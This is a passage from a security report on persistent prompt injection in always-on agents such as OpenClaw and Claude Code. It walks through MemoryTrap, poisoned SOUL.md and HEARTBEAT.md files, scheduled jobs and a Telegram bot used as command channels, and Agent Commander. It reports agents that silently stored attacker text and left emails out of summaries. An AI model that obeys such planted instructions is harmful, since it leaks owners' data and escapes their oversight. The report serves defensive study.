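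The difference between models matters because the files remain when the model changes. A user close to a usage limit may switch to a cheaper model, or the agent may hand part of a task to a subagent that runs on one. The cheaper model then reads the same line and may follow it where the first model did not. In the single-session test, Haiku followed the instruction targeting the key in 80% of trials. An owner who switched from Opus to Haiku could therefore lose the key because of an instruction that had already failed on Opus. Gadgil and colleagues did not test such a switch, since each sequence used one model throughout, but the risk follows from their two sets of figures.

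The same split appeared when two different instructions were planted in sequence. Opus had the lowest average obedience rate (18.3%) but kept both instructions most often (93.3%). GPT-5.2's rates were 22.5% and 23.3%.

Each rate comes from ten trials, so small differences could easily be due to chance. For example, Haiku printed the key in 80% of trials in the single-session test but in 60% in the first session of the longer test, although the task was the same.

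### MemoryTrap

Habler and Amy Chang at Cisco found MemoryTrap in Claude Code, a deployed product, and had disclosed it by mid-April 2026.

The attack began when a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. Claude offered to install the packages the project required, and the user approved. Such packages can run code during installation, a feature that attackers have long abused. Here the code overwrote Claude Code's memory files for every project on the computer. It also changed a global hook, a script that runs before each user prompt and adds its output to the context window.

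The version that Cisco examined loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as guidance from the user. In a harmless first test, the researchers planted an instruction to begin every answer with a particular phrase, and Claude followed it. They then planted false security advice. When they asked where to store an API key, Claude recommended putting it directly in a source file that other people could read, and gave no warning. The effect persisted across projects and reboots.

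One of the researchers wrote *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* for OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks. The post stresses how normal the sequence looked. Claude noticed missing packages and offered to install them, as a coding assistant should.

In version 2.1.50, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that user memories no longer go into the system prompt. This gave planted text less authority but did not stop scripts from adding it. According to Cisco, Anthropic considers the computer's user fully trusted, allows scripts running as that user to change settings and memories, and expects users to check the packages they install. On that view, the attacker had already succeeded when the installation code ran. As in the HiddenLayer attack, code first wrote the hostile text to memory, so MemoryTrap is evidence about what happens once such text is stored, not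 about how easily a model can be persuaded to save it.

Later results also suggest that the fix was narrow. Wang and colleagues tested version 2.1.228 and found that Claude Code still stored and followed outside rules, whether it ran on models from OpenAI and Google or on Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 5.5. Gadgil and colleagues note that, unlike Cisco, they attacked files that users write and expect the agent to obey. A developer cannot stop the agent from reading those files without removing the feature.

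### From constructed tests to real use

The experiments are least realistic in how the instruction gets stored. Yang and colleagues sent their agents to the hostile page repeatedly, Wang and colleagues asked theirs to adopt a convention, and Gadgil and colleagues planted the text themselves. None of these experiments reliably measures how often an agent would store an instruction after meeting one hostile message in ordinary use.

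*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested a working OpenClaw agent, running GPT-5.4, connected to Discord and a test mail server. The inbox held four unread emails, including one from the attacker disguised as a note the owner had sent himself. When the user asked for a summary, the agent wrote the attacker's text into its persistent user profile and left that email out of the summary. Discord showed only the chat messages, so the user saw neither the email nor the change to the profile.

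This run shows that one email can be enough, but not how often the attack works. The early attempts in *Bad Memory* failed. The disguise may have helped here, and so may the target, since a user profile is meant to hold personal facts, whereas an instruction file sets rules. The two studies also used different agents and models, so their results do not really contradict each other.

An attacker may not need the model to write anything, because people copy instruction files and skills from public repositories into their workspaces, along with any hostile text in them. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign that used malicious skills on ClawHub, a public source of agent skills, to poison SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. An experiment that begins with the hostile text already in the file is therefore fairly realistic for an owner who installs such a skill.

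Newer models may resist better than those in the main tests, several of which date from 2025. But the more recent Claude Haiku 5.5 was still vulnerable when Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated shopping, travel, code-repository and knowledge pages. It stored a rule from the page's text in 60% of cases and later made the attacker's choice in 42.5%. When the same words appeared only in an image, it stored the rule in 52.5% of cases and made the attacker's choice in 40%. With a clean image, it made that choice in 2.5% of cases.

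Most of these experiments measured a wrong name in a document or a bad recommendation, but a C2 channel needs the agent to contact the attacker repeatedly. Only the agents in *Zombie Agents* did something similar, and those were simple research builds. *Bad Memory* gives some indication of how stronger models might respond. In single sessions, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused to print the private key in every trial but installed the flawed package in 90% and 80% of trials, respectively, because the instruction looked like normal project setup. A stored instruction like HiddenLayer's, to check the owner's supposed to-do list, may look just as routine.

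## Scheduling features and action without the attacker present

A stored instruction has no effect until the agent runs again, but an always-on agent's timers can start a run while the owner is asleep and the attacker is doing nothing. An attacker can use three timers: the heartbeat, the agent's built-in scheduler and the operating system's scheduler. Deleting the agent's memory does not reliably clear any of them.

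### The heartbeat

OpenClaw turns the heartbeat on by default, so an attacker does not have to create it. According to OpenClaw's documentation of 29 April 2026, each heartbeat is a full run of the agent loop in the main session, the ongoing conversation between the owner and the agent. Sharing the session lets the agent use what the owner has said, for example by watching for a courier's email after the owner mentions a late delivery. But text that the agent fetches during a heartbeat can also remain in the context window when the owner next asks a question.

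If HEARTBEAT.md existed but held no instructions, OpenClaw skipped the run to save the cost of calling the model. An injection that added an instruction to an empty HEARTBEAT.md would therefore also have started the runs that carried out that instruction.

The owner saw very little of this. When nothing needed attention, the agent gave a fixed all-clear reply, which OpenClaw discarded, and the chat interface hid the exchange. OpenClaw also did not send heartbeat alerts to an outside messaging service by default. The session transcript could still contain the run, but the owner would have had to open it.

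According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, by 12 October 2026 a private note called scratch had replaced HEARTBEAT.md, and alerts went to the owner's direct messages by default. The heartbeat still ran in the main session. The agent could record a result without notifying the owner, and OpenClaw then added it to the context of the owner's next message.

In November, an ordinary job replaced OpenClaw's heartbeat, but it still uses the main conversation. OpenClaw's upgrade tool copies supported text from HEARTBEAT.md into the new job, and its documentation of 24 November doesn't mention any check on who wrote that text. Text that an attacker added to the file could therefore remain in the new job after the file is gone.

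### The agent's own scheduled tasks

A scheduled task has its own instruction and timetable. The owner can create one with a command, or the agent can create one by calling the scheduler tool, usually because the owner asked for a reminder. Maloyan and Namiot found that the 27 April 2026 version of OpenClaw reserved this tool for the owner. The restriction stops a stranger in a group chat from using the tool, but an email the agent has read can still influence a task the agent creates at the owner's request.

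The creator of a job also chooses its context. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, as of 30 April 2026, a job could run in the main session, in a fresh session, or in a named session that built up its own history. A fresh session started without the earlier conversation. Unless the job used a lightweight option, it still loaded the instruction files, so a poisoned SOUL.md would have reached it too.

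By default, a job in a fresh session posted a summary to the chat, where an owner might notice it. The job could instead send its result to a web address or not send it at all. Owners could list their jobs and read the run history, but they had little prompting to look if a job posted nothing to the chat. A recurring job stayed enabled after a failed run, with pauses of up to an hour between attempts.

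OpenClaw kept the jobs in a file separate from its memory, so deleting MEMORY.md would have left every job in place. It loaded the jobs again after a restart, but they ran only while its gateway was running. The gateway is the process that connects the agent to its tools and chat services.

By 22 November 2026, OpenClaw listed commands and scripts, as well as messages to the agent, as things a scheduled job could carry. Nous Research's undated documentation for Hermes Agent, a similar open-source agent, also describes jobs that run without calling the model. If an attacker gets such a job created, the model has no chance to refuse when it runs. To prevent runaway loops, Hermes disables its scheduling tools during scheduled runs, which should also stop a hijacked job from using those tools to create more jobs.

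### The operating system's scheduler

Operating systems have their own schedulers, such as cron on Linux and Task Scheduler on Windows, which run backups and software updates. A program running under the owner's account can usually schedule another program for that account, and so can an agent that can execute commands there. At the scheduled time, the operating system starts the program with the owner's permissions. No model is involved unless that program calls the agent.

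Maloyan and Namiot group these timers with triggers outside the agent, such as the command line's startup file. In one attack they sketch, the owner asks the agent to follow an online guide to configuring the command line. The agent copies an extra line from the guide into the startup file, and that line then runs whenever the owner opens a command window. Maloyan and Namiot considered this plausible but had not fully traced whether OpenClaw would let the agent write to that file.

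An operating-system task does not appear in the agent's chat or job list, and it survives deleting the agent's memory or removing the agent. If the task starts ordinary malware, the attacker has a conventional implant. The attacker still needs the agent if the task only puts malicious lines back into an instruction file, as in Zenity's OpenClaw demonstration, but the task can restore those lines shortly after the owner deletes them.

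| | Heartbeat | Agent's scheduled task | Operating-system task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can create or change it | OpenClaw creates it; the owner and the agent can change its instructions | The owner, or the agent through its scheduler tool | Usually any program under the owner's account, including an agent that can execute commands |
| Context | The main conversation by default | The main conversation, a fresh session or a named session | None, unless the task starts the agent |
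| What the user sees | Nothing, if the agent reports nothing | A chat summary, or nothing, depending on the job | Nothing in the agent's interface |
| After deletion of the agent's memory | The timer continues, and so do the instructions unless the owner also clears the checklist | It continues | It continues, even without the agent |

### How often a hijacked agent can check in

An agent with a heartbeat every 30 minutes checks in 48 times a day. If the attacker posts an order at a random moment, the agent collects it after 15 minutes on average and 30 minutes at most. With a task that runs every two minutes, the agent checks in 720 times a day and the average wait is one minute.

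The delay adds up when each order depends on the result of the previous one, as when the attacker lists the files before deciding which to take. An attacker who replies promptly to each result must wait almost a full interval for the next check-in. The last column below applies when the agent returns every result immediately and the attacker always replies before the next check-in.

| Interval | Check-ins per day | Average wait for one order | Time to collect ten successive orders |
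|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 30 minutes | 9 hours 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 720 | 1 minute | 19 minutes |

A half-hour delay is long for an attacker exploring a computer step by step, but short enough for stealing a password or forwarding new mail. The attacker can also put several instructions on one page.

Heartbeats are less regular in practice. In the April version, OpenClaw skipped a heartbeat and retried it later if the agent was busy, and the timer could not run while the computer was off. Owners could also restrict heartbeats to certain hours. With OpenClaw's example window of 9 am to 10 pm, the agent would check in 26 times a day, and an order posted at a random time would wait almost three hours on average, because orders posted at night would not be read until morning.

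Frequent check-ins also cost money. According to the April documentation, a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At the higher rate, 48 heartbeats a day would use about 4.8 million tokens, and 720 would use about 72 million, which the owner might well notice on the bill. An operating-system task that only runs a script uses no tokens.

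### Background reading and the owner's conversation

Hostile material can also enter long-term memory through the shared session. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether false claims in posts an agent read during a heartbeat could influence its later advice. The posts contained no commands to the agent, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense.

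The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and ran the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw on Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave five agents different personalities. They also prepared nine false claims, some recommending a software version with a known security flaw, some promoting the riskier of two fictional financial services, and some citing academic papers that did not exist.

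In the first experiment, the agent read a post during a heartbeat, and the user then asked it a related question in the same session. When the post appeared to come from a moderator and every comment supported it, its false claim misled the agent with the "bold" personality in 61% of cases and the "skeptical" one in 17%. Agreement among the commenters mattered more than the author's status, and an attacker can easily fake agreement with extra accounts. Access to web search did not reliably help, partly because the agent did not always use it.

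The next experiment tested whether the claim survived into a new session. After the heartbeat, the agent did some unrelated tasks, and the user then asked it to save its notes. These requests ranged from a casual hint to an explicit instruction. The researchers then started a new session and asked a question that the claim was relevant to. They repeated the test with the false post hidden among 19 harmless ones. The table gives the averages for the runs without web search.

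| Request to save | One post: saved | One post: misled later | One in 20: saved | One in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Save what you have learned today | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Review the session and save useful findings to MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

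The percentages are consistent with 45 runs, one for each combination of agent and claim, so the 28.9% in the last row would be 13 runs. Web search reduced the highest figure for misled agents from 75.6% to 42.2% with a single post and from 17.8% to 11.1% in the larger feed.

In these tests, the heartbeat put a stranger's claim into the conversation, but no agent saved a false claim to long-term memory until its owner made a routine request to save something. An owner who says "save what you've learned today" probably means their own conversation, not a forum post that the agent read in the background.

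These results do not demonstrate a C2 channel, because nobody sent the agents new orders. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to flag false information as suspicious than an explicit command, but they did not compare the two. The results also come from one model family. The researchers used Haiku 4.5 itself to judge whether each answer was misleading, and checked a sample by hand.

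On 16 February 2026, after the experiments, a contributor proposed a fix in OpenClaw's issue #17804 that would remove a heartbeat from the session transcript if the run ended in the all-clear reply. This might have prevented many of the measured effects, because the false post would be gone from the transcript by the time the user asked the agent to save its notes. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the tests with the fix, so their percentages apply only to the January version.

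They argue that the wider risk remains because the agent still processes background material in the same context as the owner's conversation, and the owner still sees little of that activity. The proposed fix also does not cover runs that end in an alert, and it would not undo anything the agent had already written to a file.

OpenClaw later added an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session. Its April documentation listed the option as off by default and gave lower cost as the benefit. The option keeps background reading out of the owner's conversation, but it would not have stopped the HiddenLayer channel, because a fresh session still loaded HEARTBEAT.md, even with the lightweight setting that removed the other instruction files.

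### Sleeper channels

The heartbeat is only one way for old text to take effect later. In May 2026, Maloyan and Namiot introduced the term "sleeper channel" for an indirect prompt injection whose entry and effect are separated in time, storage and surface. A surface is a route in or out of the agent, such as email or a group chat. In their fictional opening example, a member of a Telegram group asks Alice's agent to install a skill for morning news. Three weeks later, Alice asks the agent for a tax summary by email, and the agent also forwards her last 50 messages to an unknown address.

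Under the formal definition of a sleeper channel, the attacker does not interact with the agent between entry and effect, so "channel" means the path from one to the other. A sleeper channel becomes part of C2 if the delayed action is a check-in that collects new orders, but it does not have to provide C2.

Maloyan and Namiot classify these attacks by where the instruction is stored when it takes effect and how far the effect is from the point of entry. The five storage locations are the current context window, long-term memory, a skill the agent wrote, an ordinary file, and a scheduled job or other external trigger. The effect may occur in the same session, in a later session on the same surface, on a different surface, in a message to one of the owner's contacts, or in a process outside the agent.

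This produces a grid of 25 combinations. Five are impossible by definition; a context window, for example, does not last into a later session. Maloyan and Namiot assign two to earlier research, leave 14 outside their scope, and illustrate the remaining four.

| How the text enters | What stores it | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A group member has a skill installed | A skill | The owner's private session loads the skill |
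| The agent summarises an email | Long-term memory | A later question prompts an outgoing email |
| An email recommends a daily check | A memory note, then a scheduled job | The scheduler runs the job |
| A web page explains how to configure the command line | A startup file | The owner opens a command window |

They worked through only the scheduled job in detail. The attack through a skill needs a workspace setting that OpenClaw did not use by default, and the other two attacks rest on assumptions they had not fully checked.

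### A scheduled job with the attacker's address

The scheduled-job scenario begins when the attacker emails the owner a harmless-looking tip about a daily "health check". The email includes a web address that the attacker controls. The agent's memory system summarises the email and keeps the address in the summary.

Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the daily health check from that email. The agent retrieves its note and prepares a scheduled job, with the attacker's address as the destination for the results. OpenClaw confirms that the request comes from the owner, who is allowed to create jobs, and accepts the address because it accepts any web address. The owner can see that the agent is using the scheduler, but not that the address came from a stranger. The job then runs every day and can send its results to the attacker.

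This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The owner approves the health check without knowing where its results will go. OpenClaw's command approval mechanism does not help, because it covers only the command tool and not the scheduler. Deleting the email or the memory note afterwards does not help either, because the job now contains the address.

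Maloyan and Namiot traced the scheduler's part of this scenario in the source code of the April version, but they cite no code for the earlier steps, in which the agent saves the address in a note and later finds the note. Their sketch of the memory attack lists retrieval of a poisoned note among the points that need further checking, and the same doubt applies here. They say the attack requires a more permissive configuration than their baseline, with the scheduler and outgoing network access enabled. OpenClaw's documentation from three days later lists the scheduler as on by default, so requiring it may not exclude many installations.

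The classification of the attack is less convincing. It places the job's effect in a process outside the agent, but OpenClaw's scheduler runs inside the gateway. An owner can therefore stop the job by stopping OpenClaw, which would not stop an operating-system task.

The scenario also is not C2 because the attacker only receives regular reports. To send new orders, the attacker would need the job to read something they could change, such as a web page.

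### The probe and its limits

Maloyan and Namiot tested the step in which the model creates the job. They prompted a model with OpenClaw's security warning about external content, the stored note inside the usual markers, and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid job that would send its results to the attacker's address, and in the other it produced an empty object. In a two-stage version of the test, the attack succeeded in 7 of 10 trials.

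The samples are small. Assuming independent trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 75% to nearly 100% for the single-stage test and about 35% to 93% for the two-stage test. The trials also cover only one scenario, so they are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a different email or a more cautious owner. Maloyan and Namiot withhold the model's name for peer review, calling it only a "frontier-class reasoning model", so other researchers cannot check whether newer models do better.

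The researchers also ran no comparison without the warning, so the results show that the warning was not enough to prevent the attack, but not whether it made any difference. There was also some reason to comply, because the owner had asked for the health check described in the email. A careful assistant would still have pointed out the unfamiliar address and asked whether to use it.

In the single-stage test, the researchers gave the model the stored note, so they did not measure how often an agent would save the email or find the note again days later. They also did not run the full attack on a deployed OpenClaw agent. They plan a larger study with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 ordinary exchanges between the injection's entry and its effect. It will also test their proposed gate, which checks where an action's inputs came from.

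## Chat integrations as a channel for the attacker's orders

A hijacked agent can fetch its orders from an outside location, as in the HiddenLayer demonstration, or receive them from the attacker through a messaging service that its settings treat as trusted. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes an attack on OpenClaw that used both methods. The attack became public in early February 2026. It began with a document and ended with conventional malware on the host.

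### Fetched and delivered orders compared

An incoming chat message starts a run of the agent loop, so an attacker who sends orders by chat doesn't have to wait for the agent to check for them. If the agent has to fetch its orders, the attacker depends on a heartbeat, a scheduled task or the owner's next conversation. Suppose an attacker sends ten orders by chat in succession and each takes the agent a minute. The agent finishes them in about ten minutes. If it instead fetched one order at each half-hourly check-in, collecting all ten would take between four and a half and five hours.

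Orders sent through chat also carry more authority than orders placed in a web page. OpenClaw marks a fetched page as outside content, which may make the model less likely to follow instructions in it, but a message from an approved account reaches the model as a user's request. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as of 8 September 2026, warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority to use them. The attacker therefore needs prompt injection only once, to become an approved sender. The model can still refuse a message that asks for something plainly harmful.

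| | Fetched orders | Delivered orders |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Up to one check-in interval | The time the agent takes to respond |
| What starts the run | A heartbeat, a scheduled task or the owner's conversation | The attacker's message |
| What the organisation can see | Web requests from the host to the source of the orders | Traffic between the host and the messaging service |
| What cuts the channel off | Removal of the stored instructions, or a block on the source | Removal of the integration or of the attacker's approval, or a block on the messaging service |

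A firewall that rejects incoming connections does not block either channel. On Telegram, for example, the software behind a bot (an automated account) can connect outwards and wait for messages.

### From a document to a Telegram bot

In Zenity Labs' scenario, an employee runs OpenClaw on a work computer with a model such as GPT-5.2. The employee gives OpenClaw instructions through the company's Slack workspace and connects it to Google Workspace, which holds the company's email, calendars and documents. OpenClaw offered the Google connection as a built-in skill early in its setup.

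The attacker creates a Telegram bot, then prepares a document with ordinary business text at the top and hostile instructions further down. When the agent processes the document during a task, the instructions lead it to add the bot as another chat integration. The instructions include the bot's token, which is the secret that lets software operate it, and an allowlist entry that adds the attacker's Telegram account to those whose messages the agent accepts.

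The allowlist entry bypasses OpenClaw's usual protection against unknown senders. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, as of 25 November 2026, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Messages from an account on the allowlist go straight to the agent.

Once the bot was running, the attacker's Telegram account received a confirmation, and the researchers could ask the agent to list the files on the user's desktop. In another demonstration, they had it find files, send the contents to a server they controlled and delete the originals. The attack no longer involved Slack or Google Workspace. The attacker could remove the Slack integration or leave it in place, and if it stayed, the employee could keep using the agent as before.

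Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack because the employee does not open a malicious link or approve the change, though the employee must still give the agent a task that involves the document. The researchers also claim that a different model would not materially change the outcome, but they report no success rate and no results for a second model. The claim is doubtful for the injection itself, because models differed considerably in the contest that OpenClaw cites. It is more plausible once the bot is in place, since most models will list files for an approved user.

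### Why removing one layer leaves the next

The agent has written the Telegram integration into its configuration, so deleting the document, closing the session or disconnecting Google Workspace does not remove it.

Removing the integration would cut off the attacker's messages, so the researchers used the integration to set up a second channel. They had the agent create a Windows scheduled task that ran every two minutes and altered SOUL.md, the instruction file OpenClaw loads in every session. The added text directed the agent to fetch further instructions and configuration data from an outside address. The attacker could then change the orders at that address without sending a chat message. This channel is slower, but it keeps working after the owner removes the Telegram bot.

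The two-minute interval determines how soon the attacker's lines return after someone deletes them, which is one minute on average and two at most. It does not determine how often the agent checks in for orders. The agent fetches orders only when it runs with SOUL.md in its context. If nobody is talking to it, it next does so at the next heartbeat, which in February came every half hour.

If the owner restored a clean copy of SOUL.md, the scheduled task would soon alter it again. Restarting OpenClaw would not help, because Windows runs the task. Deleting the task would stop the rewriting but leave the lines already in the file, so the owner would need to delete the task first and then restore the file.

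Finally, the researchers had the agent download and run an implant made with Sliver, the framework that Rehberger had used against Claude. The implant gave them control of the host without the agent, so removing OpenClaw, its configuration and its workspace would not have ended their access. Zenity Labs does not show the implant surviving a reboot, but as long as any earlier layer remained, the attacker could have told the agent to restart it.

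### The claim that no software vulnerability is required

Zenity Labs says that "no software vulnerability is required" because all the attacks abuse intended capabilities. The demonstration supports this in a narrow sense, since OpenClaw lets its agent add integrations, edit SOUL.md and run commands, and the researchers did not need a stolen password or a programming error. According to Underhill, there was no indication as of 4 February that anyone was using the attack in the wild.

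The claim is less certain for the step that added the bot. Zenity Labs withheld the injection text and does not specify which tool changed the configuration. It may have been OpenClaw's `gateway` tool, which an agent could use at that time to change settings. Versions from spring 2026 had a guard on this tool to keep the model away from settings belonging to the operator, the person who runs the installation. By early May, OpenClaw's maintainers had published two advisories about gaps in that guard.

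OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, holds copies of both. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), dated 25 April, describes how a prompt-injected model with access to the tool could save changes to the sandbox policy, authentication and other protected settings. The maintainers rated the flaw as medium severity and extended the list of blocked settings in version 2026.4.20.

That list was still incomplete. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), dated 5 May, explains that the maintainers updated the list by hand and that it had fallen behind as the number of settings grew. Some of the exposed settings affected command execution and credential forwarding, and a change could survive a restart. The flaw's severity score was 8.8 out of 10, which counts as high. In version 2026.4.23, the maintainers reversed the rule so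 that the model could change only a few named settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) list the two flaws under their numbers in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Neither advisory mentions Zenity or includes a new chat integration among its examples. The April rule would still have blocked an agent from adding a Telegram bot through the `gateway` tool, because integrations are not among the permitted settings. It would not have stopped an agent with an unrestricted command tool from editing the configuration file directly. OSV lists the version that introduced the flaw as unknown, so the advisories do not establish whether the guard existed when Zenity Labs ran its attack.

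### Design flaw, configuration error or vulnerability

The label affects how the problem gets fixed. A vulnerability gets a catalogue number and a fixed version that owners can install. A configuration error is left to each owner to fix, and a design flaw may be fixable only by changing how the agent works.

MITRE argued for a design flaw in its February investigation. It said the most dangerous attacks on such platforms may abuse trust, configuration and autonomy to turn features into routes to compromise, rather than rely on low-level bugs alone. Zenity's attack fits that description well, because text in a document could influence the agent in the same way as the employee's request, and the agent could then change who was allowed to instruct it. Patching the Telegram integration would still have left the attacker with Discord, WhatsApp or the command tool.

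OpenClaw's documentation supports the view that much depends on configuration. In its guidance of 8 September 2026 on prompt injection, OpenClaw concedes that determined human attackers still defeat strong defences, with published success rates above 80%. It therefore advises owners to limit risky tools to trusted agents and to run sensitive tools in a sandbox, which owners must turn on themselves. *Tool and agent permissions*, as of 26 October 2026, recommends denying the `gateway` and scheduler tools to any agent that handles untrusted content.

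An owner who followed all this advice would probably have stopped most of Zenity's attack. But the advice is hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's assurance in November that owners on the default settings are "in good shape". According to Zenity Labs, the default configuration in February had no firm rule that would have prevented the attack. An owner who keeps the recommended defaults and asks an assistant to read a document has not misconfigured anything in the ordinary sense. A warning limited to agents that handle untrusted content applies to almost every useful agent.

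Whether the attack exploited a vulnerability depends on which boundaries the software is supposed to enforce. OpenClaw's September policy excludes "prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass". If an injected instruction leads the agent to run a command that the owner's settings allow, the maintainers would close a report of it without action. The policy does not discuss Zenity's demonstration.

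Adding the attacker's account to the allowlist is a harder case for that policy, because it gives a stranger the permission that the list exists to withhold. OpenClaw lets only administrators change a channel's allowlist, but GitLab's advisory database describes a flaw that let a logged-in program with limited rights do so. That flaw did not involve prompt injection. The May advisory, which does cover prompt injection, states that the model "is not a trusted principal", so a request from the agent is not enough to show that the owner wants a change.

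Other parts of the policy are hard to reconcile with that principle. The trust model treats anyone who can modify the configuration as a trusted operator. As of 10 September 2026, OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* rates the remaining risk of configuration tampering as medium because it "requires local access", and lists file permissions as the only current protection. An agent that runs under the owner's account already has local access and usually the necessary file permissions, so an outsider who can steer the agent does not need either.

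No single label therefore covers the whole attack. Under the standard the maintainers applied in April and May, an injection that uses the `gateway` tool to change a protected setting exploits a vulnerability. The Windows task and the implant were possible because the maintainers chose to allow unrestricted access to commands by default. "Design flaw" describes those steps better than "configuration error" because the weakness existed before the owner configured anything.

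The maintainers have since narrowed the first route further. By 26 October 2026, the `gateway` tool could no longer write configuration. To make a lasting change, an agent must request it through a separate tool, and OpenClaw checks the request against the permissions of the current run. In restricted runs, a person must approve the change. In the default mode, called Full Access, OpenClaw still carries out permitted changes without asking, so the owner may not see a request before it takes effect. As of 27 November 2026, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* still lists a configuration integrity check as a recommendation for later work.

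### Results sent through ordinary services

The attacker's messages to the Telegram bot would not appear in the company's Slack or Google Workspace records. However, network monitoring software could register a connection to Telegram, and the altered configuration remains on the host. Zenity Labs's description of the bot as a control channel "outside organizational visibility" is therefore accurate for the Slack and Google Workspace records but too strong for the company as a whole. The researchers published no traffic measurements, so their demonstration does not show how a well-monitored company would fare.

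Defenders can see the connection more easily than they can recognise it as hostile. An agent whose owner uses Telegram contacts the same service, from the same program, whether it is answering the owner or the attacker. Encryption hides the messages from an outside observer. Timing helps little, because people set up always-on agents to work at night and report when they finish. The sequence of actions can also match normal use, since an agent that finds a file and sends it to a chat may be doing what its owner asked.

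The Zenity scenario is somewhat easier for a defender than this case. The employee used Slack, so traffic from OpenClaw to Telegram would have been new on that computer. The first file theft also sent data to the attacker's own server, which the employee had no work reason to contact. Telegram traffic would not stand out at a company that already allowed agents to use it, and an agent that returned results as chat messages would not need to contact the attacker's server.

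As of October 2026, OpenClaw's default settings let an agent with the message tool take a request in one service and send a message through another, for example from its web chat to a Discord channel. A report sent through a different service from the one where the task began is therefore not suspicious in itself. Owners can confine messages to the original conversation, but OpenClaw notes that this setting does not replace restrictions on files and commands.

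The same difficulty arises when an agent sends results from the owner's email account. The mail provider sees a valid login and a real sender whether the message is legitimate or hostile. The two cases differ in who receives the information and whether the owner asked for it to go there, and network traffic alone seldom reveals either. Blocking the service would also stop legitimate messages, and although a company can perhaps do without Telegram, it is unlikely to block its own email.

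## How reliably a hijacked agent keeps obeying

A model that followed the first injection may not follow a later order. Johann Rehberger, who built the ZombAI channel in ChatGPT, ran into this problem when he tried to keep several always-on agents under control.

### Agent Commander

In March 2026 Rehberger presented Agent Commander, a control server for hijacked agents, on Embrace The Red. He connected three kinds of agent to the server, each by a different route. Kimi Claw, a variant of OpenClaw, analysed a document that contained an injection. OpenClaw received a hostile email, which the test agent read without being asked because it reacted to new mail automatically. NanoClaw, a smaller alternative to OpenClaw, visited a hostile web page.

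In OpenClaw, the injection added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, which the agent worked through every 30 minutes by default. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the injection created a recurring scheduled task instead. The approach doesn't depend on a heartbeat, as long as hostile text can lead the agent to set some kind of timer.

Some models were easier to attack than others. NanoClaw did not specify a model by default, so the underlying software fell back on a very old one, which Rehberger thought was Claude Sonnet 3.5. He found that attack very easy. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attacks, but after some testing he found injections that worked reliably against it too. Many OpenClaw owners assign the heartbeat to a cheaper model, so the model that handles the check-ins may be weaker than the one the owner talks to.

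### Giving an agent a goal

The operator of a conventional implant sends exact commands, such as one that lists the files in a folder. With Agent Commander, the operator describes a result in ordinary language. In one demonstration, Rehberger asked OpenClaw to go to the Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to his server, and the agent had to work out the steps.

This lowers the skill an attacker needs. The same sentence may work on both a Windows laptop and a Linux server, even though the commands would differ. It can also save time. When asked to survey the computer and write a summary, one of Rehberger's examples, the agent can make the intermediate decisions in a single run instead of waiting for a new order at each step. A goal can also cover a long-running job, such as watching a website for changes.

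An attacker who sets the agent a goal in plain language gives up control over the method. Rehberger expects attackers to lose some control over what exactly happens, because the systems they direct are probabilistic. The agent may choose a clumsy route, stop halfway or wrongly report that it has finished. If no report arrives, the attacker may not know whether the model refused, misunderstood the order or never ran because the computer was off. A plain-language goal also reveals its purpose, which gives the model more grounds to refuse and leaves investigators a readable record if the owner keeps logs.

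### What happened to the hijacked agents

Hijacked agents did not always keep obeying. One OpenClaw agent identified the added heartbeat instruction, but only later, while summarising its daily notes for a memory file. Another began to ignore the heartbeat instructions entirely after a while. Agents sometimes carried out only part of their instructions, and Rehberger says this was especially true of the initial injection.

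Rehberger reports no success rates. His post mentions an attack that succeeds about 50% of the time, but he labels the figure a random number. He also doesn't give the number of agents, how long they ran or how many check-ins they completed. His observations establish that prompt-level control worked on three kinds of agent in early 2026 and that it could fail after the initial injection had succeeded, but they don't show how often it fails. They also aren't a basis for ranking the three products, because the route of entry, the timer and probably the model differed between them. Rehberger refined at least some of his attacks before he demonstrated them, so a criminal's first attempt might well do worse.

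Rehberger does not say whether the agent that identified the instruction warned its owner or removed the text. In the memory experiments described earlier, models sometimes recognised a hostile instruction but left it in the file. An agent's refusal therefore does not expose the attack unless the owner finds out.

### An illustrative calculation

An unreliable agent can still be useful to an attacker if it checks in often. Suppose that it obeys each check-in with probability p, and that each check-in is independent of the others. The probability that it obeys at least once in n check-ins is

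P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent checks in for an order 48 times a day and independently obeys each one with probability p = 0.1, the chance that it obeys at least one order in a day is 1 − 0.9^48, or 99.4%.

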